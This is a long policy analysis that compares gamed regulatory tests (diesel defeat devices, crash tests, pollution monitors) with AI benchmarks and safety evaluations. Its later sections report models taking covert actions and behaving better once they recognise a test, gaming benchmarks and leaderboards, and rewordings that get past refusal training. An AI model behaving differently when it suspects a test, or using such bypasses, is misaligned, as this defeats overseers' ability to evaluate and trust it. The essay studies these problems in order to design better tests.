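The manufacturers largely won the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The court held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. Showing that the controls work worse outside the test is not enough. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emissions limits outside the test. Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case* reports that the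 court upheld two of 38 allegations, one against Mercedes-Benz and one against Peugeot-Citroën. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the judge found that the Mercedes device had not in fact made the emissions controls less effective.

The court's definition of a defeat device may still change. The judge said that a broader definition would have covered devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents many of the owners, says the ruling departs from several decisions of the European Union's highest court. The High Court refused permission to appeal in October, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported, and the owners' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

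The case also shows that tuning is hard to prove afterwards. The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. The court found that analysing a car's design on paper would usually not prove that a setting had made the controls less effective. It also found that none of the methods for isolating the setting's effect on emissions was entirely satisfactory.

A similar law for AI would forbid developers from programming a model to recognise the 200 questions in the earlier example and behave differently on them. It might still let them concentrate all their safety training on the subjects those questions cover. A rule that depends on the developer's purpose would also be hard to apply to a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

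### The widening gap in European fuel figures

Legal tuning can have large effects when a whole industry does it. European carmakers have to limit their cars' carbon dioxide emissions, and for years officials measured them only in a laboratory. Klier and Linn cite the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, which found that emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and by 40% in 2014.

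The research group attributed the growth of the gap to manufacturers making more use of the tolerances and flexibilities in the procedure as the limits became tighter. A constant gap would suggest only that the test was unrealistic, since no laboratory test reproduces all real driving. Changes in how people drive might explain some of the growth, but they seem unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

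The effect on climate policy could be severe. In 1998 manufacturers agreed with the European Commission to cut emissions from new cars by 25% over ten years. Suppose a car's official emissions, measured in the laboratory, fell by 25%, from 100 units to 75, while the gap between official and real emissions rose from 8% to 40%. Its real emissions would fall from 108 units to 105, or by less than 3%.

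The United States used laboratory tests too, but the EPA typically lowered the fuel economy ratings it gave to consumers by about 20% to bring them closer to real driving. It also tested cars on the road after at least 10,000 miles and again after more than 50,000. Correcting a score works if the error is stable and similar across manufacturers, so it works less well if some tune their cars to the test much more than others do.

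European cars' nitrogen oxide emissions were further from the official figures than their carbon dioxide emissions were. One road-testing study that Klier and Linn cite found that they averaged seven times the latest limit. The European Union introduced an on-road test in September 2017, but allowed cars to exceed the limit in it by 110% until 2020 and by 50% afterwards. Klier and Linn say this weakened the rules. Even so, a car that emitted seven times the limit would have to cut its emissions by 70% to reach the 2.1 times allowed at first.

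Roadside measurements of passing traffic have since found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars that had to pass the on-road test. Progress on fuel consumption has been less secure. Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. The International Council on Clean Transportation later found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption for new combustion-engine cars in Germany grew from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% by 2022. Carmakers may have been learning to tune their cars to the new test. They also had a reason to declare high figures at first, because Europe was going to use them as the baseline for later targets.

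### Cars strengthened on one side

The clearest case of design tuned to a single scenario comes from car crash tests, and it involves no software or deception. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer 25% of its front. This resembles hitting a tree or pole with one corner of the car, and is dangerous because the impact misses the car's main energy-absorbing structure. IIHS always tested the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no front passenger.

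IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had the top rating, "good", for driver-side protection. Only one performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In a Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

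Those two cars looked different on each side once engineers removed the bumper covers. Two others, a Subaru Forester and a Mazda CX-5, looked symmetrical, but their structure still intruded much further on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side. Nobody could see that difference, so an inspector with a design checklist might have passed both cars.

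Some of the difference had innocent causes. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and crash results vary a little between tests. IIHS said these factors could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V, but they can hardly explain a difference of 13 inches. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more cars quickly. Manufacturers that followed this advice protected drivers better but left front passengers waiting for the same improvement, and more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

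IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. According to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, cars needed a good or acceptable result to win IIHS's highest award from the 2018 model year. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the first cars IIHS rated had a poor or marginal structure. But these were midsize cars, which may never have had weak structures on that side.

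A later group of small SUVs makes a fairer comparison. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of the seven were rated good, compared with one of seven in 2016. If nothing had changed, chance would produce an improvement this large about 5% of the time. The groups are too small for this to be conclusive, but the result fits the obvious explanation that manufacturers strengthened the passenger's side once IIHS began rating it.

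Tuning can also make a product more dangerous in conditions the test leaves out. When American manufacturers first designed airbags to meet a performance standard, the test used a dummy the size of an average adult man, so the airbags inflated with enough force to protect someone of that size. They saved many people, but they also killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model to refuse anything that resembles a test question on poisons. The model would then fail to help a parent whose child has swallowed one.

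### Cleaner air every sixth day

A regulator can reveal both what it will measure and when. The EPA checks whether American counties meet national limits on particulates, the fine particles in polluted air. Many of its monitoring sites sample only once every six days, because this costs about $21,000 a year per site, while daily sampling costs $41,000. The agency publishes each year's sampling calendar in advance.

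Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of airborne particles from 2001 to 2013 to find out what happened on the five days between sampling days. The sampling days fall on a different day of the week each time, and nothing else that affects pollution is likely to follow a six-day cycle. So a difference between sampling days and other days is good evidence that people were responding to the sampling schedule.

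The air contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on sampling days than on other days, a gap about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that sampled every sixth day closed. It was close to zero in counties whose air had recently been clean, but rose above 7% when pollution had been approaching the legal limit.

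A gap of that size could let a county pass when its true average was over the limit. One limit was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county's true average was 15.5 and its air was 7% cleaner on sampling days than on other days. The monitor would record an average of about 14.6, and the county would appear to comply. In practice the gap was large only at critical times, so the effect on a three-year average would usually be smaller.

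Local governments probably played a part too. EPA penalises whole counties, and the penalties include stricter permits for factories and the loss of federal money for roads. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks the public to pollute less, on a sampling day. Gaps tended to be large where wood-product manufacturers were concentrated. These plants pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, which may make it easier to choose when to cut production.

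Local officials can also switch off the monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Random sampling dates would make it harder to clean the air just for the test, but they would not help if the people running the monitor could choose not to record the result.

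### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses the plants

The reliability of test results depends on who runs the test. In January 2025, the EPA announced a settlement with the truck maker Hino, which the US government accused of regularly altering emissions test data for over a decade. The case covered about 105,000 highway engines. A better test procedure would not have stopped a company from changing the data afterwards.

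The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. The economists randomly assigned 473 plants either to this ordinary system or to a new one that allocated auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Under the new system, other inspectors also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

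Under the ordinary system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The pollution limit and the method of measuring were the same for both groups, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives. Because the economists changed several incentives at once, the experiment cannot show how much was due to the source of the fee and how much to the repeated measurements.

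In a second experiment, published in 2018, the same four economists asked whether inspectors should choose which plants to visit. Working with Gujarat's environmental regulator, they doubled the rate of inspections at a random group of plants and required that the extra visits be assigned at random. The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors, who could choose where to go, found more of the extreme polluters, which were also the plants the regulator was most willing to punish.

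The economists then modeled the regulator's choices mathematically and estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. The figure depends on the model, but the experiment still suggests that randomness should not be treated as the only alternative to a fixed schedule. Experienced inspectors often know where to look, and a rule that treats every plant alike makes no use of that knowledge. But discretion can be corrupted, which is one reason to keep some random visits.

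AI developers often test their own models or pay outside experts to do it. The Gujarat audits suggest that a regulator should at least control who chooses and pays the testers, and should repeat some of their measurements. They also suggest that testers should be free to investigate whatever looks suspicious instead of giving every model the same 200 questions.

### Known tests that made products safer

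Crash tests are also the best evidence that published tests can work. By 2016 most car models had earned good ratings for more than a decade in the older IIHS "moderate overlap" test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. After the institute introduced the small overlap test, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. Manufacturers most often strengthened the compartment around the occupants. With a secret test, they would have known less about what was wrong and found it harder to check whether a new design had fixed it.

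IIHS has also estimated from real accidents that a driver whose car is rated good in the moderate overlap test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one whose car is rated poor. It is unlikely that this difference arises only because safer cars may attract more careful drivers, since it is large and the comparison is among people who have already crashed.

The crash tests worked better than the diesel tests partly because they were harder to cheat on. A manufacturer that reinforces the driver's side has to do so in every car it sells, and the reinforcement also protects drivers in real crashes. Emissions controls are run by software, which can change the settings as soon as the test ends. A test is more likely to produce real improvement if the easiest way to pass it is to make a lasting change to the product. AI models are closer to the engine software, because a model can behave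 well in one situation and badly in another that differs only in wording.

Manufacturers also did better when they had to prepare for more than one scenario. IIHS repeated its moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two SUVs, including the Toyota RAV4 that did so badly in the small overlap test, and both would have earned good ratings. The institute attributed this to manufacturers selling the same models around the world, including in countries that drive on the left and test the other side of the car. Several regulators with different tests had produced a more balanced design than one regulator with a single test. Governments might lose this benefit if they agree on one international battery of AI tests.

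A tester can also publish the procedure but choose part of it at random. Mays, a journalist at the car-shopping site Cars.com, reported that IIHS picks one side at random when it tests the strength of a car's roof. A manufacturer that reinforced only one side would have a 50% chance of a bad result, so manufacturers reinforce both. This is the hidden test from the economists' model, but with two routes to close instead of 100, so a single random draw is enough. An AI regulator that draws its questions at random has far more routes to cover, so it would need to draw many questions.

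## Experiments on AI models and fixed tests

Road tests exposed the diesel engines because researchers could measure the same car inside and outside the laboratory. AI researchers can make a similar comparison by testing a model on questions or situations that its developer could not have prepared for. They have found three ways a fixed test can mislead. Its questions may leak into the training data by accident, the developer may tune the model to them, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did. Each problem needs a different remedy, but researchers can rarely tell from a score alone which one is present.

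### Fresh copies of a public test

The most direct check is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and give the model both sets. If the model does worse on the new questions, exposure to the old ones probably raised its score on them.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers paid people to write 2,108 similar problems without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. After more checks, they kept 1,205.

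Three checks indicated that the new problems were about as hard as the old ones from GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two AI models that were older than GSM8k, and so could not have seen it, did about equally well on both sets.

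These checks matter because accuracy may fall on a new test simply because the test is harder. In 2019, Recht and colleagues made a new version of ImageNet, a famous test of whether software can identify objects in photographs. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than tuning, because the models that had improved most on the old photographs had also improved most on the new ones.

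In the arithmetic study, accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the models from France's Mistral showed a consistent drop, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised those problems. The rank correlation was about 0.6, so memorisation probably explains some of the drop but not all. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

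The leading models may have done so well because their developers removed leaked questions from the training data, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that leaks hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from leaks. If they are right, the result is reassuring only about tests that the best models find easy, since a leak can add little to a score that is already near 100%.

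Harder tests have shown more signs of leakage. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) tested models on problems from mathematics competitions as soon as the competitions took place. It found strong signs that a 2024 American competition had contaminated the models' training data, although the best models also did impressively on new and harder contests. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) gave models descriptions of software faults and asked which file contained the fault, without showing them the code. The best result was 76% on projects in a popular benchmark and 53% on other projects. Some of that difference may arise because the benchmark uses unusually well-known software, which models would know well even if it weren't in a benchmark.

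### How a coding benchmark wore out

That benchmark, SWE-bench, is also the best-documented case of a test losing its value. In August 2024 OpenAI published an improved version called SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault and the unfixed code, then writes a change. Automated checks that the model can't see test whether the change works. AI developers soon began to quote their scores whenever they released a model.

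In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some of the original human fixes or the exact wording of some task descriptions.

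OpenAI also found that many of the automated checks were faulty. It asked engineers to review 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one check required a specific function name that was not in the task description. About 82 tasks were therefore flawed, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%.

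These two faults make each other worse, because a model that has seen the answer can also meet the unstated requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail that the hidden check required and that appeared in the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. It is therefore hard to know how much of that rise came from better programming.

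The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed", and its researchers Brand and Denain rate the risk of contamination as high. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also describes how much results depend on how the tester runs the test. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human solution. In February 2026 it improved the software tools it gives to models and raised the limits on how much text they can process, and scores rose significantly. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) criticizes developers for publishing coding scores with very little information about such choices, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

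Even a genuine pass may be less useful than it looks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review changes that had passed the automated checks, and they would have rejected many of them. Those changes met the criterion but not the requirement, in the terms used earlier for performance standards, and this can happen without any leak or tuning.

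OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which seemed to suffer less from leakage. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The original benchmark had lasted 18 months. If a government took as long to write AI test questions into law as Britain once took to write factory regulations, the test would no longer be useful by the time it was enforced.

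Some test makers now replace their questions regularly. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer, gives six models' scores on the old and new versions of the company's coding test.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
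| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The six models were within 8 points of each other on the old version and are 22 points apart on the new one. The developers of the lower four may have tuned their models to the old test. But Cognition also made the new tasks larger and the marking stricter, and weaker models may struggle more with harder work. Only a new version as hard as the old one could distinguish between these explanations.

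### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also get a better score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best one. This works even if nobody has seen the questions in advance.

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, has no fixed questions. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

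In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On a chess-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. Some of that gain could be real, because one version may be better than the others. But Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by entering identical models, whose scores differ only by luck.

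The same trick would work on a safety test. In the invented battery of 200 questions about pathogens, a model passes if it gets fewer than 100 right. A model whose true accuracy on such questions is 55% should fail, but it has about a 7% chance of passing. If its developer submits 10 equally dangerous versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A regulator could prevent this by registering every attempt before it begins and counting the failures.

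Singh and colleagues also tested tuning directly. They trained copies of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then compared the copies' answers with another model's on a separate set of prompts similar to the site's. The copy without any Arena data won 23.5% of these comparisons, and the copy with the most won 49.9%. Its score on a general-knowledge test did not improve. The comparison prompts were not in the training data, so the model must have learned what sort of answer wins votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings of this kind measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users, not how well it does long and important tasks.

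This result complicates the case for writing new questions each year. New questions stop a developer from memorising answers, but the developer can still learn the style of the test. A regulator would have to vary the form of the questions as well as their content.

### What scores can't reveal about motives

A model's lower score on new questions does not show whether anyone inflated its earlier score on purpose. Developers train coding models on public software because it is the best material available, and the benchmark's tasks come from the same software. Some of the test material would likely end up in the training data even if everyone acted in good faith. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public ranking did much worse on the new arithmetic problems, and took this as a sign that their developers were mainly gaming the test. That is plausible,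 since those models were known mainly for their high ranking, but careless handling of data could produce the same scores.

The evidence about Chatbot Arena is stronger because it records companies choosing which scores to publish. But a company may have tested 27 versions to find the best product and gained the higher ranking as a side effect.

Motives are just as hard to establish when a company criticises a test. OpenAI announced the flaws in SWE-bench Pro shortly after a rival model, Grok 4.5, overtook its own. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported accusations that OpenAI was changing the exam because it was a bad loser. The timing is awkward, but OpenAI's motives don't affect whether the tasks are broken, and other people can check them.

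The Grenfell inquiry learned of Celotex's intentions from records and testimony, but experiments on a finished model provide no comparable evidence of what its developer intended. A law that banned tuning a model to a test only when the developer intended it would therefore be difficult to enforce without access to training data and internal messages. A regulator could avoid the problem by testing every model on fresh questions and using that score, whatever caused it to differ from the score on the fixed test.

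In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking should come with an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the marking, checks for leakage, and a second score on a cleaner part of the test. This would not prove anyone's motives, but it would make inflated scores easier to spot.

### Whether safety training holds outside its test

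Most of these studies concern tests of skill. With safety tests, a better score may also have nothing to do with work on safety. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing used in training. A developer could do better on them just by building a more powerful model, and then present the result as progress in safety.

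A safety score that rises with a model's ability can still reflect a real improvement. If more powerful models make fewer mistakes about medicine, their users are safer in that respect. But a regulator should be wary of such a test, because it would tend to fail small, harmless models and pass the most powerful ones. It is better to compare models of similar ability. If models at a certain level usually score 80 and a new one scores 85, the extra 5 points may reflect work on safety. Tests of dangerous knowledge are less open to this problem, because more powerful models tend to have more of that knowledge and so are less likely to pass.

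Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training. Li and colleagues (2024) published WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with a method for making a model forget such material. On the biology questions, the method cut one model's score from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general test hardly changed. Judged only by a fixed set of tests, this would be an excellent result.

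Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the supposedly removed abilities from models treated with this method. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested several removal methods and recovered 88% of the original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information. Hiding information may be adequate protection when a company runs the model on its own computers and controls what users can do to it, but it is much weaker protection when the company publishes the model for anyone to download and modify.

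Leaving the material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training their models. The models' knowledge of the subject stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on such text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with existing methods after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question. A low score on the same benchmark can therefore mean different things depending on how the developer achieved it.

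Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, has similar gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. It complied with 1% of them when asked directly. After a simple rewording that kept the meaning, and with up to 20 attempts at each request, it complied with 88%. The extra attempts account for some of the increase, but a developer relying on the direct requests would still have been badly misled. When the researchers trained an older model on examples of the same rewording, it learned to refuse requests reworded that way, but a developer would have to find any other gap before training against it.

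Newer safeguards have done better against people who were free to invent their own attacks. In 2025 Anthropic tested programs, separate from the model, that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding an approach that worked on all the forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a more practical version, and within a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge. A regulator can learn more from an open-ended test like this than from a list of known prompts, because it measures how much effort a new attack takes.

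### Right once and right every time

Asking a model each question only once can also hide how inconsistent it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test of 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each prompt several times on 18 models.

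The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The gap was much larger for weaker models. One smaller model solved nearly every group when given several chances, but only 19% of groups consistently. Visual problems accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text problems.

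These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once. They also aren't evidence that developers tuned their models to the test. Developers had little chance to prepare for it, because the researchers wrote the starting prompts themselves and published only about 20% of the test.

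Consistency matters more for safeguards than for most other uses. Suppose a safeguard blocks each harmful request 97% of the time, and its failures are independent. A regulator that tries each request once will record a score of about 97%, but someone who makes the same request 10 times has a 26% chance of getting through at least once. The test should therefore repeat and reword each request, and the pass mark should apply to the worst result for each request.

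### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognised one of Apollo's alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. To check whether it would, Apollo Research edited the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the organisation, describes the results in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model took more covert actions, such as secretly breaking its instructions, when the researchers deleted passages in which it noted that it was probably in a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. This is good evidence that recognising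 the test caused some of the good behaviour, because the researchers changed only the reasoning.

The same work raised a doubt about training models not to scheme. According to Longterm Wiki, such training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but signs that the model recognised tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. A rise of about 2 percentage points is too small to explain a fall of more than 12, so most of the improvement was probably real. This conclusion holds only if the model says so whenever it suspects a test.

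Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a study presented at NeurIPS in 2025, identified internal activity associated with recognising a test. Strengthening or weakening that activity changed how some models behaved on safety tasks. A model may answer a harmful request more readily if it classifies the request as a test, because the answer would have no real consequences. So a regulator can't correct for recognition by assuming that every model is slightly more dangerous than its score suggests.

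The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on tests of the model. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

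A simple calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Let *a* be the share of test conversations in which the model recognises the test, and *u* the rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't. If it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, the test will record a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *u*.

With *a* at 43% and *u* at 2%, the measured rate is 1.1%, so the true rate is less than twice the measured rate. If the model recognised 98% of tests, the measured rate would be 0.04% and the true rate would be 50 times as high. By this calculation, the Mythos 5.2 figure is worrying, but the test still has some value.

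The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise mild and extreme scenarios as tests, which is probably wrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that clear cases of recognition appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and a few other settings. Those may be the scenarios in which a model would otherwise behave worst, so the test could miss more than the formula suggests. The digest also shows that counting a model's comments about being tested is an unreliable way to measure recognition. Mythos Preview made such comments about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic thought this was mostly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

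More realistic tests may help, though small changes seem to achieve little. Longterm Wiki reports that in some tests for scheming, models put the probability that they were being tested at 90% to 98%, and that rewriting the tests lowered this only to between 80% and 90%. There seems to be a sharp boundary between these tests and realistic scenarios, for which models put the probability at just 10% to 30%. Ivanov, an independent researcher, has since reported alignment tests that models could not distinguish from records of real use. He also points out that results can be just as useful when a model always suspects a test, because it can behave better in tests only if it can tell them apart from ordinary use.

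A fixed, published test battery is especially easy for a model to recognise. Its questions, and discussions of them, can enter the training data of every later model, which may then learn that the questions belong to a test even if it never sees the answers. A test made from records of real use avoids this only while it stays private, and a regulator would have to replace it if the records leaked.

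## Government AI tests in use: China's published standard and the secret American benchmark

China and the United States both have government tests of AI models in use. China published a standard that lists the dangers to test for, the number of questions to ask and the score to reach. The American government classified its benchmark and has refused to release even the rules for taking part. Neither has published a fixed list of questions, so their experience bears only indirectly on the proposal to publish one. It does show the results of publishing everything except the questions, and the objections people raise when a government publishes nothing.

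### China's 31 risks

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public and mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final text in *Cybersecurity Technology* (CSET, 2026). Companies that would have to meet the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

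The "T" in the standard's name means that it is recommended, not legally binding. But most companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a model. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise thought the standard might become binding in practice because it covers the documents that companies submit when they apply.

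The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, the company must write a minimum number of test questions.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
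| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example about medicine | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides which risks the other 870 cover. The company must update the bank at least once a month.

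### The pass marks

For the main test, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and has people mark the model's answers. The tester then draws at least 1,000 questions and has software mark the answers. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Another test measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should refuse all concern the political and discrimination risks in the first two groups. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second.

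The limit on needless refusals is a good idea, because otherwise a company could pass by making its model refuse everything. However, the questions the model should answer are mostly about China's political system, culture, geography, history and national heroes, with some on gender, age, occupation and health. Testing with these questions would reveal whether a model refuses to discuss the Ming dynasty, but probably not whether it refuses to help a vaccine researcher.

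The 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000. This looks lenient, but it is partly justified because the standard applies only to the model's direct output, before any other program has processed it. Companies must also monitor what users type, so a separate filter may stop some of the bad answers from reaching anyone.

Using one average for all 31 risks is harder to defend. Endangering someone's physical or mental health counts as one risk and has a minimum of 20 questions, which is 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that got all 20 wrong would lose about one percentage point. A model could fail completely on eight of the risks in the last three groups and still pass comfortably if it did well on everything else. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

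Like the offshore regimes, the standard mixes several kinds of rule, and much of it doesn't test the model. Some parts are prescriptive. For instance, a company must keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, update it every week, and reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy". Other parts are management-based duties, such as auditing software for security flaws and keeping records of staff training.

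### Companies that set their own exam

In the earlier example of a test battery, the regulator wrote the 200 questions. Under the Chinese standard, the company writes them, so it may be able to write an easier test instead of tuning its model to pass.

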